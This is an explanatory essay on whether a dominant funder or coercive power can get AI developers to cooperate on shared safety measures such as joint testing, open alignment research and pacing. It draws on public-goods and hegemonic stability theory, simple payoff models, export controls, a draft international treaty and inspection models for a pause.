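# Whether a dominant funder can sustain cooperation on shared AI safety measures among developers

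## Why developers underprovide safety measures that benefit them all

A shared safety measure in artificial intelligence (AI) is a practice or project that benefits developers other than the one that pays for it. All developers would be better off if every one of them took part, but each may do better still by leaving the cost to the others. If they all reason that way, the measure never happens. Climate policy and disease control have the same problem. One remedy, which scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s, is a dominant funder: an actor that has far more resources or leverage than the others and uses that advantage to secure their participation.

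One such measure is joint testing before release. Developers run common tests on their unreleased models and share the failures they find, so that one company's discovery can help its rivals avoid the same accident. Another is openly published alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. A company that publishes a good method pays for it alone and gives it to every competitor. The most costly of these measures is probably pacing, in which developers agree to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Each developer gives up revenue and has to trust that the others are not secretly moving faster.

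Frontier developers are the companies and state projects that train the most capable AI models. Compute-poor actors are the far more numerous states, companies and research groups that lack the computing power to train such models but still face the risks. A dominant funder could be a state, which can spend public money, legislate and restrict exports, or a foundation, which can make grants but cannot fine anyone. It could also be a company or group of companies, which may have leverage if the others depend on it for chips, cloud computing or access to its models.

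### AI safety as a public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) draws on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to examine whether AI safety fits the economic concept of a public good. Its sixteen authors come from institutions including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tsinghua University and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise.

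The idea rests on two properties: whether a supplier can shut people out, and whether one person's use leaves less for the next. A public good has neither barrier. Nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and enjoying it does not use it up. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. A club good is one that many can share but from which the members can exclude outsiders, such as a satellite network or a subscription journal. (Ocean fish stocks are open to all but run down with use, and an oil reserve is both closed and exhaustible. Economists call these common and private goods.)

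Public goods are prone to free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without contributing to it. Club goods are less prone to it because members can make entry depend on a contribution. Published alignment research is close to a pure public good. So is a slower pace of development, because a developer that refuses to slow down also gets the extra time and may use it to gain ground. Joint testing is only partly a club good, because participants can keep the detailed results to themselves, but outsiders also benefit if testing prevents a disaster.

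A company that spends on safety bears the whole cost but captures only part of the benefit, so it spends less than would be best for everyone. Similarly, a government may hold back on safety because it fears that a rival will put the equivalent resources into offensive capabilities or economic advantage, and the rival may hold back for the same reason.

Blomquist and colleagues treat only some aspects of AI safety as public goods. The reduced risk may reach everyone, but the computing power, research money and specialist staff that produce it are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. A dominant funder that cannot exclude anyone from the benefits of safer AI may therefore still be able to attach conditions to the inputs.

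Blomquist and colleagues also raise several difficulties for anyone who wants to pay for shared safety, including what they call the "safety-capability paradox". Some safety work is separate from capability work, such as incident-response protocols, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful content. But research on reliability makes a system more useful as well as safer, and so may research on scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check unaided. A government that funds open research of this kind may also help a competitor, and it will consider that risk before signing an agreement.

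At present it is fairly clear that the leading developers and their governments should make their own systems safe. If safety becomes everyone's responsibility, that duty may become less clear, and companies that expect to have to give away their safety advances may invest less in producing them. Countries that mostly use AI built elsewhere may also see safety requirements as an unfair limit on their development, much as developing countries saw limits on emissions. Climate negotiators responded to that concern with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries were to do more.

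Blomquist and colleagues are ambivalent about great powers. A powerful state may gain enough from a safety measure to supply it whatever other states do, and the rest of the world would benefit too. But a state that acts alone may also alarm its rivals and speed up the race, which would reduce the benefit.

This work is conceptual: it proposes a research agenda and does not estimate how much safety work is missing or what it would cost. Earlier international statements differed on what the public good was. The scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety mainly meant technical safety measures and verification, while the signatories of the Manhattan Declaration that same month meant scientific understanding of AI. Calling AI safety a public good therefore explains little without specifying which measure is meant and who can be excluded from it.

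### How competition adds to the problem

Free riding would be a problem even among developers with no interest in beating one another. Frontier developers are rivals, which makes it worse.

In most industries, outside pressure keeps products reasonably safe. Customers pay less for dangerous goods, courts award damages and regulators set minimum standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all then at OpenAI, argued that these pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and often the company that built it cannot either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. A company can also pay damages only up to what it owns, so it gives too little weight to the very worst outcomes. The paper's argument about regulation is now dated, because hardly any regulation was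 aimed at AI when it was written.

Askell and colleagues argue that racing creates a collective action problem among developers: all would prefer general cooperation, but each believes its own interest lies in defecting. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company that trims its testing can move faster and improve its expected place. Its rivals' expected places get worse, so they trim too. They all end up in roughly the positions they would have held anyway, but with more dangerous systems.

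The argument is weakest in its assumption that being first to market brings a large advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants often do better than pioneers, and that the race to cut safety weakens where the first-mover advantage is small. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases.

They also stress that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing in research and products. That is true of joint testing and published research, but harder to claim for an agreement to slow down, because it would limit the speed of development itself.

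### Four developers and one measure

In a small example of these incentives, four frontier developers can each join one shared safety measure. Each developer that joins gives up 10 arbitrary units and provides a benefit of 4 units to each of the four, whether or not they have joined.

Joining costs a developer 10 units and creates 16 units of benefit, shared equally among the four developers. The group gains 6 overall, but the joiner loses 6 because it receives only 4 of the 16. If all four join, each receives 16 and nets 6 after the cost of joining. If three join and one holds out, the hold-out receives 4 from each of the others at no cost and nets 12.

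| Number of other developers that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |

In every row, joining leaves a developer 6 worse off than holding out. So nobody joins, and all four end with nothing when each could have had 6, even though none of them is careless about safety or mistaken about the benefits.

Trust alone would not give these developers enough reason to cooperate; their payoffs would also have to change. Askell and colleagues name five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs: a larger gain when everyone cooperates, a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone, a smaller prize for whoever defects alone, and a worse result when everyone defects. In their account, a company has reason to cooperate if the expected value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting,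 given what it believes about the others. Let *p* be one developer's estimate of the probability that the other three all join, and suppose that otherwise none of them does. Joining is then worth 6*p* − 6(1 − *p*), or 12*p* − 6, and holding out is worth 12*p*. Holding out is therefore worth 6 more at any value of *p*, even when the developer is certain that the others will join.

A subsidy is money, computing power or access that a developer receives only if it takes part. A sanction is a penalty for staying out or breaking the rules. Either will change a developer's decision once it shifts that developer's payoff by more than 6. For example, a subsidy of 7 for joining or a fine of 7 for staying out makes joining the better choice in every row of the table.

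The developers in this example choose once and never meet again, whereas real companies deal with each other for years and can reward or retaliate. Askell and colleagues warn that one-shot games overstate the difficulty of cooperation for this reason. However, the example understates the difficulty of enforcement. Subsidies and sanctions work only if someone can tell who has joined, and in practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement to develop AI responsibly.

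### Hegemonic stability theory and the four positions

Sovereign states have no government above them to pay the subsidy or enforce the sanction, so hegemonic stability theory claims that international cooperation needs one dominant state, a hegemon, to supply or enforce it. The political scientist Robert Keohane coined the name in 1980, though he did not accept the theory; Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, credits the idea to Charles Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner. They generalised from two periods of unusually open trade and finance, one under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and the other under American dominance in the mid-twentieth. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, separated two strands of the theory. In the benevolent strand, the dominant actor pays for the shared good itself and tolerates free riders, while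 in the coercive strand it makes the others contribute. Snidal pointed out that both strands assume that the issues at stake are public goods and that the other states cannot organise collective action themselves.

Neither assumption is safe, and the theory has fared poorly against the historical record. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) described it as "rather thoroughly discredited" and found little empirical evidence for it. The paper still held that the distribution of power plainly affects how states cooperate, but said the field lacked a credible account of how.

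Applied to AI developers, the dispute yields four positions. The first is that a dominant funder can sustain shared safety measures by paying for them itself or by subsidising everyone who joins. The second is that money will not be enough, and the funder must also punish those who stay out or cheat. The third is that developers and states can sustain cooperation without a dominant funder, much as Hausken and Plumper (1997), in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers*, modelled several leading states supplying public goods jointly. The fourth and most sceptical is that depending on a dominant funder is unwise even where one is willing, because it can withdraw its money or bend the rules to suit itself.

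## The case for one dominant payer

The best-known argument for a dominant actor that pays comes from *The World in Depression, 1929–1939* (1973), by Charles Kindleberger, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kindleberger concluded that the depression that began in 1929 was so deep and lasted so long because no country had taken responsibility for the international economy. He had seen a country take that responsibility in the late 1940s, when he worked at the US State Department on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for post-war Europe, and helped to estimate the needs of the sixteen countries that received the money. Cohen suggests that Kindleberger's theory was in a sense the Marshall Plan "writ large".

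### Kindleberger's stabiliser

Kindleberger gave the leading country, or stabiliser, three jobs. It had to keep its market open to goods that producers could not sell elsewhere, make long-term loans abroad when business was slack, and lend quickly in a panic to those who had run out of cash. A revised edition in 1986 added managing exchange rates and coordinating economic policy. These jobs burden the stabiliser most in a slump, when its own producers want protection and its own banks are nervous. But every trading country benefits, including those that do nothing to help.

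The banking crisis of 1931 was central to Kindleberger's account. In *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, Eichengreen and DeLong describe how it began in Vienna, a fairly minor financial centre, and spread to Berlin and then to London and New York. German banks held deposits in Vienna, London banks had lent to German ones, and the failure of one big bank made investors fear for the others. Prompt lending might have contained the damage, but no country was both able and willing to provide it.

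Britain had done the job until 1913 but no longer had the resources. Kirkus Reviews, reviewing the book when it came out, noted that Britain was preoccupied with the pound and jobs at home, and had turned towards the Commonwealth. The United States had the resources but put its domestic interests first and did not yet see the role as its own. In Kindleberger's words, "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Each country then protected itself, which left them all worse off.

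*Hegemonic stability theory* (Webb and Krasner, 1989) argues that economic stability is a public good, and that small and medium-sized countries are tempted to free ride on it because their own contributions would hardly change the outcome. In this account, only a very large country has both the power to supply stability by its own actions and enough at stake to want to.

That explains why somebody large has to pay, but not why Kindleberger insisted that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The three futures he feared in 1973 help explain his reasons: the United States and Europe would compete for leadership; one would be unable to lead and the other unwilling, as in 1929–33; or each would hold a veto and neither would propose a programme.

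A simple game supports the same conclusion. Teaching notes from the University of Warwick describe two allied countries that each receive a benefit *B* if at least one of them pays a cost *C*, which they split if both pay. If *B* is smaller than *C*, neither will pay alone. If *B* is larger, each would pay if it were sure the other would not, but would prefer that the other paid. Two countries that can both afford the cost may therefore each wait for the other to pay, while a country that is the only one able to afford it gains nothing by waiting.

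Kindleberger found international institutions with real authority more attractive than a single leader, but thought them perhaps the least likely outcome because they were so difficult to create. In *The 1930s and the 1980s*, Kindleberger (1988) offered American leadership as only one possible explanation for the better handling of debts, exchange rates and tariffs after 1945, alongside the growth of economic knowledge. The historical case for a single leader is thin because it rests on two periods with a leader and one without, and much else differed between them.

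### When one member gains enough to pay alone

The economist Mancur Olson had already made a more general version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that large groups usually fail to provide themselves with public goods unless they can force members to pay or offer a separate benefit to those who do. This is why states tax their citizens and trade unions demand compulsory membership. The exception is what Olson called a privileged group, in which at least one member gains enough from the good that it would pay the full cost alone if necessary.

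The condition is that the largest beneficiary's own gain exceeds the whole cost. If the good is worth *V* to the group as a whole, costs *C*, and the largest beneficiary receives a share *s* of the value, that member will pay alone if *sV* > *C*. A large share helps, and so does a cheap good. The other members' gains do not enter the condition at all. (The political scientists Duncan Snidal and Joanne Gowa later objected that a few large members acting together might do as well as one.)

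None of the four developers in the earlier example meets Olson's condition. Joining the shared safety measure costs a developer 10 units and creates 16 units of benefit. A developer would therefore join unprompted only if it received more than 10/16 of that benefit, or 62.5%, but each receives 25%.

A funder outside the group can change this without paying the whole cost. If all four developers join, they spend 40 between them. But joining leaves each of them only 6 worse off, so the funder has to cover just that 6 and add a little to tip the decision. With a subsidy of 6.1 for each developer that joins, the payoffs become:

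| Number of other developers that join | Payoff from joining, with subsidy | Payoff from holding out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 8 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 12 |

Joining is now slightly better in every row, so a developer does not have to trust the others or guess what they will do. All four join, and the funder pays 24.4. The funder gains 5.6 overall if their participation is worth 30 to it, as it might be to a government whose citizens would suffer from an accident. Each developer ends with 12.1 instead of nothing, and 12 of that comes from the other three joining.

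Insuring each developer against being the only one to join would cost the funder less, but it would fail here because a developer that expects the others to join still does 6 better by staying out. The funder could instead subsidize only some of the developers. If it can afford two subsidies, the two developers that receive them join and end with 4.1 each, while the two that stay out get 8 each. Those that join may resent this, and the next developer to receive an offer has good reason to ask for more.

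The result in this example also depends on how much the funder itself gains. If full participation is worth only 20 to the funder, it will not spend 24.4 and the measure fails, even though the funder and the four developers would together have been 44 better off. A real funder would also have to estimate the figure of 6, which developers know better than it does and have reason to exaggerate.

### Why the largest ally pays the most

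In the mid-1960s, many Americans complained that the United States carried too much of the cost of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), its military alliance with Canada and much of western Europe. In *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, Zeckhauser recalls meeting Olson in the summer of 1965 at RAND, an American research institute, when Olson's book was still an unpublished draft. RAND gave them a joint assignment, which led to a theory of why large allies pay more.

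Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same costs for defence. Each buys defence until one more unit is worth less to it than the unit costs. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so it wants more. Once Big Atlantis has bought that amount, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none.

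The result is less extreme once the model allows for income. A country that receives free protection is in effect richer, and it may spend some of what it saves on its own defence. But the larger country still bears more than its proportional share. Suppose Big Atlantis is twice as large as Little Atlantis, with the same income per head and the same tastes, and spends twice as much on defence. An extra unit of defence then costs both countries the same but is worth twice as much to Big Atlantis. Either Big Atlantis will want to buy more or Little Atlantis will want to buy less, and either way Big Atlantis's share rises.

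Olson and Zeckhauser then looked at fourteen NATO members in 1964. The United States, by far the largest economy, spent 9.0% of its national product on defence. Belgium spent 3.7%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg, the smallest, 1.7%. Across all fourteen, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the share spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean a perfect match. The correlation was moderate and the sample small, but the result was statistically significant, and the correlation was somewhat stronger in the 1960 data. The clearest exception was Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy but spent 7.7%, probably in large part because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. That spending served a purely national purpose, and in the model a country that gets private benefits from its forces will pay for more of them.

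They found a similar pattern at the United Nations, where larger economies came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full. For foreign aid, one set of figures showed that richer donors gave a larger share of their income, but in another the relationship fell just short of statistical significance.

Those who favour benevolent leadership accept that the leader will carry a disproportionate share of the burden, because they think the good would not otherwise be provided. Kindleberger described a leader as willing to carry "an undue share of the burdens". Olson and Zeckhauser attribute the imbalance to self-interest, since the largest member gains most from each additional unit of the good and therefore pays most. They thought that lecturing the smaller allies about fairness was inappropriate and useless, because those allies were following their interests just as the large ones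 were.

But Olson and Zeckhauser did not recommend leaving things as they were. An efficient alliance would keep adding defence until the combined value of one more unit to all its members fell to the unit's cost. The largest member stops earlier, when the unit's value to itself alone falls to that cost. The alliance therefore gets less defence than its members would want if they could share the cost of additional units, even when the largest member pays generously.

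"An Economic Theory of Alliances" favored sharing the cost of each additional unit in fixed proportions. NATO already did this for common facilities such as pipelines and supply depots, and smaller members tended to pay a larger share of their income for these than larger members did, the reverse of the usual pattern. This is evidence against the claim that one member has to carry the burden, but it is limited because the facilities were a small part of NATO's total costs, stood in continental Europe, and eventually became the property of the host countries. The members also had to negotiate the percentages first, a step that a single payer can skip.

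### What one funder could do for AI safety

Applying this to AI developers takes some care, because Kindleberger's version of the theory assumes that everyone shares an interest in the good and that only the difficulty of acting together holds them back. Webb and Krasner contrast it with a version, developed by Gilpin and by Krasner himself, in which states also worry about who gains more. Frontier developers plainly worry about that too. Joining a safety measure may lose them ground to rivals, so a subsidy that covers only the cost of testing will be too small.

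A subsidy would be unnecessary if developers did enough on their own. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found only limited evidence on how well these measures work in the long term.

In 2019, Askell and colleagues made an early case for changing developers' incentives. They proposed correcting misconceptions about AI development, collaborating on shared research, opening more of the work to oversight, and giving companies incentives to meet ethical and safety standards. They addressed these proposals to AI companies and other interested parties in general, so they were not arguing for a single funder.

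Later economic work has modelled subsidies more often than it has advocated them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses a provider that sells access to its AI model to other firms. Those firms bear some of the costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one, which gives the provider some reason to invest in safety. The paper compares ways for a regulator to raise that investment. Fines and audits do so without extra public money, but they reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety investment and profits, but they need funding. This is close to the argument for a rich payer, because companies have reason to welcome a subsidy and would be more likely to resist a fine. However, the paper does not single out subsidies as the best tool, and it mainly models a supplier and its customers rather than rivals in a race.

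The case for a single funder is mostly practical, since it can decide quickly. If a new kind of failure appears in one company's model, a single funder could pay for emergency tests at all the others within days, while a committee of governments might still be discussing who should contribute. In the Vienna crisis, a modest problem similarly became a very large one while the countries that might have helped looked after themselves.

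A single funder that gains enough from the measures to pay for them alone also doesn't have to negotiate how to split the cost. If three governments each want the tests to happen, each has a reason to understate its interest and let the other two pay. This recreates among the funders the free riding they set out to solve among the developers. The single funder can avoid this problem even if others benefit too, but whether any existing AI safety fund is large enough depends on what the measures cost.

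Common conditions matter most for joint testing. Three funders could easily ask for three different test procedures, and developers would produce results that nobody could compare. A single funder can require the same tests, the same reporting deadline and the same rules on who sees the results. It can also offer non-cash support that developers want, such as computing time, and withhold it from those that do not take part.

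The funder can also pay more to those who join first. In the example, the subsidy of 6.1 leaves a lone joiner only 0.1 ahead, which would not persuade a cautious board that doubted its own cost estimate. A payment of 8 would leave the joiner 2 ahead. The funder could offer 8 to the first developer and 6.1 to each of the others, for a total of 26.3, and the later developers could see the scheme working before they decided. However, each developer might wait to see whether the rate rises, so the funder would have to announce in advance that it will only fall.

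### Paying for good behaviour and inviting threats

A funder that pays developers to maintain safety measures gives them a reason to threaten to drop those measures. A company could announce that it is thinking of cutting its safety tests and wait for an offer, or cut them and then ask for money to restore them. In the example, if each developer's participation is worth 10 to the funder, a developer that knows this has no reason to settle for 6.1. It can claim higher costs and hold out for 9.

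Olson and Zeckhauser argued that the smaller party usually has the advantage when allies bargain. The large ally values the common good more, so it loses more by withdrawing its contribution, and even if it bargains well, it can win only a small addition from a small partner. Its threat to leave is also hard to believe when the consequences would be irreversible. A funder known to fear an AI catastrophe would be in much the same position with developers.

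The usual answer to this kind of problem is to pay only for verified steps beyond a fixed baseline. The funder would record what each developer was doing on a set date before announcing the scheme. It would then publish one rate for each further step, such as submitting a model to a common set of tests, and pay after an independent body had confirmed the step. A developer that dropped its existing tests would earn nothing by restoring them, because they were part of its baseline. The funder would offer developers that made threats the same rate as everyone else.

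This works reasonably well for testing, since an outside body can confirm that a model went through a particular procedure. It works much less well for pacing, where the baseline is how fast a developer would have moved without the payment. Nobody can observe that speed, and a company could inflate the baseline by announcing ambitious plans. The slowdown itself is also difficult to verify. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing firms, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

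Even for testing, the baseline cannot stay fixed for long. Tests written for one generation of models may reveal little about the next, so the funder must revise its list of steps, and every revision gives developers another chance to bargain. A strict baseline is also unfair to companies that were careful before the scheme began, because they get nothing for work that less careful rivals are now paid to start. The funder could fix this by paying for the level of safety a developer reaches, regardless of where it began, but it would then spend part of its money on work that developers would have done anyway.

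## The case for a dominant power that also punishes

A developer that turns down a subsidy is no worse off. A coercive leader penalizes refusal, which matters most with states and companies that would not take part for any sum the funder could afford.

The theory comes mainly from Krasner and Gilpin. In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Krasner argued that a dominant state favours open trade because openness raises its own income, growth and political power. Other states may resist, since open trade can make them dependent or unsettle their societies. The dominant state can win them over with access to its large market, or pressure them by withholding aid or undercutting their exporters in other countries. Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) applied similar reasoning to international rules in general, arguing that they partly reflect common interests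 but rest mainly on the power and interests of the strongest states. Snidal likened such a leader to a government that supplies public goods and taxes other states to pay for them. Those states still gain if the goods are worth more to them than the tax, but the leader sets the tax.

A leader that can punish is attractive for AI safety because it does not have to be generous. A government that wants joint testing for the sake of its own citizens can make the developers pay for it. Compulsion also makes each developer less afraid of falling behind, because its rivals must comply too.

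Krasner tested his theory on six periods between 1820 and the 1970s, and the distribution of power explained trade policy well in only three. Between the world wars, for example, the United States did little to reopen trade even though it was by then the largest economy. Krasner argued that this happens because states keep their old policies until a crisis forces a change. If he is right, a state can go many years without using its power to enforce rules.

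### A penalty in place of a subsidy

In the example with four developers, joining the shared safety measure always leaves a developer 6 units worse off than holding out. Suppose the dominant power pays nothing to developers that join and imposes a penalty of 6.1 on each one that holds out.

| Number of other developers that join | Payoff from joining | Payoff from holding out, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
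| 0 | −6 | −6.1 |
| 1 | −2 | −2.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 6 | 5.9 |

All four developers join, so nobody pays the penalty and each ends with 6. With the subsidy of 6.1, each ends with 12.1 and the funder pays 24.4. Developers would rather have the subsidy, but the penalty leaves them better off than having no measure.

Unlike a subsidy, which the funder pays when it works, a penalty hurts the punisher when it fails to deter. A government that cuts off a foreign developer gives up export sales and risks retaliation. Once a developer has held out, punishing it may bring no immediate gain, so the developer has reason to doubt the threat. If the developer sees an even chance that the dominant power will notice, and an even chance that it will then act, the expected penalty is only a quarter of the announced one. The announced penalty would therefore have to exceed 24. But a harsher penalty usually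 hurts the punisher more as well, which makes the threat less credible.

The dominant power may also be unable to punish everyone. Suppose it can punish only one hold-out and picks at random. If each developer expects the other three to join, it knows it would be punished for holding out, so all four join. If each expects the others to hold out, it saves 6 by doing the same and faces a one-in-four chance of losing 6.1, or about 1.5 on average, so nobody joins. The dominant power could avoid this outcome by publishing the order in which it would punish hold-outs. The first developer on the list would join to avoid certain punishment, the second would then face the same choice, and so on down the list.

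### The levers that exist

Governments and companies already hold several levers over AI developers, though they created most of them for other purposes.

| Lever | Who holds it | Legal basis | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Foreign buyers of advanced chips, some overseas data centres and foreign users of American models |
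| Blacklisting on the Entity List | US Commerce Department, with other agencies | Regulations under the same Act | Named organisations and anyone who supplies them with controlled American technology |
| Fines and market restrictions | European Commission | EU AI Act of 2024 | Any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU |
| Government contracts | Each government's purchasing bodies | Procurement law | Developers that sell to that government |
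| Access to cloud computing and models | Cloud companies and frontier developers | Private contracts | Customers that rent computing power or pay to use a model |

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing military uses. Chinese developers could still rent such chips in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts that too. Some data-centre operators need permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Moonshot, a Beijing developer that rents computing power overseas, expects the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown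 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

These controls can hurt a developer, but they are poorly suited to securing cooperation. A penalty changes behaviour only if the target can escape it by complying, and these controls depend on where a company has its headquarters. A Chinese developer that submitted every model to joint testing would face the same rule as one that tested nothing. The Commerce Department will review requests case by case, so it could favour developers that take part in safety measures, but the rule's aim is to limit Chinese access to computing power. The controls may also become less effective as Chinese chips improve. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom VOA interviewed, called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

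The closest the United States has come to using export controls for AI safety was against an American company. On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own staff, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic shut both models down for every customer to ensure compliance. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the weaknesses this exposed minor. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s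 Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reported that the Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July. The government had penalised Anthropic heavily within hours, but other developers could learn little about how to avoid the same treatment because the government had not explained what Anthropic had done wrong.

The government was more cautious with a Chinese company that same month. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the government considered blacklisting DeepSeek, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between the two countries' presidents. The United States had blacklisted Zhipu, another Chinese developer, in January 2025, also on national security grounds, and Zhipu has continued to release new models. China can also retaliate.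 In October 2026 it proposed its own export controls on AI technologies, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) compared to its existing controls on technology for processing rare earths.

The EU has the enforcement powers most directly designed for safety. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them. They are also weaker against a developer with few European customers, which could give up those sales and continue training elsewhere.

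Governments can use contracts to discourage safety measures as well as to encourage them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026. The dispute was over limits that Anthropic had placed on military use of its models. Cloud companies could in principle refuse to rent computing power to developers that skip safety tests, but they would lose large customers, and some of them train frontier models themselves.

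### Chinese models trained on American ones

Several of these levers were used at once in a 2026 dispute over distillation, the practice of training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

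In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and blacklisting for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft of intellectual property. American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators that month. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against theft, but made no concrete commitments (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, so the two governments would first have to agree on what counted as a breach. Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the United States had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation.

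American developers tightened their safeguards against distillation without waiting for their government, and that contributed to the delay of Zhipu's next flagship model, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times. This is some evidence that companies can withhold something valuable from their rivals without help from a state. However, the developers were protecting their products, and blocking distillation does not make anyone test a model more carefully.

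### A coalition that punishes outsiders

The fullest proposal for using such levers to promote safety is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. The treaty would take pacing to an extreme by halting, possibly for decades, progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks.

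The United States and China would lead the coalition. It would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because better methods could make smaller runs dangerous.

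The coalition would first offer outside states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If they refused, members could deny them chips and chip-making equipment, much as Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Members could also impose economic sanctions and visa bans, and as a last resort disrupt a project approaching superintelligence. Scher and colleagues consider global enforcement essential. They estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did.

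The plan is most convincing about restraining outsiders. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain, so two states with enough influence over that chain could stop most others from competing, although a harsh embargo might push excluded states into a rival bloc. The plan is weaker on the two leaders themselves, because no higher power could punish either of them. They would have to agree voluntarily and find a way to hold each other to the agreement before their coalition could coerce the rest of the world. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, that the United States would give up its lead in AI, and that inspections might leak sensitive information.

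### How long inspectors would have to catch a cheat

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the American economist Li Gan (2026) models that problem with two rival countries that pause their AI capabilities work but continue safety research. One country leads by six months. If the leader stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would take twelve months to catch up, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. The leader would therefore have up to twelve months to discover the follower's secret project and restart its own.

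That window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, so a secret project that starts later runs faster. After a year of the pause, the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same as on the first day.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time. If the other discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get the racing payoff of 1. With a probability of discovery *q*, cheating is worth *q* + 3.2(1 − *q*), which equals the 2.5 from compliance when *q* is about 0.32. Inspectors therefore have to catch only about a third of cheating attempts to make cheating unattractive, although 68% of attempts would still succeed at that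 rate.

To keep the same chance of discovery in half the time, the countries need twice as much inspection. Neither country will spend more than 1.5 on inspection, because that is what it gains by pausing instead of racing. In the main example, they reach that limit in month 18.9 of the pause, when the window falls to 6.9 months. More inspection could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it.

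| Terms of the agreement | Last month in which it can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never |

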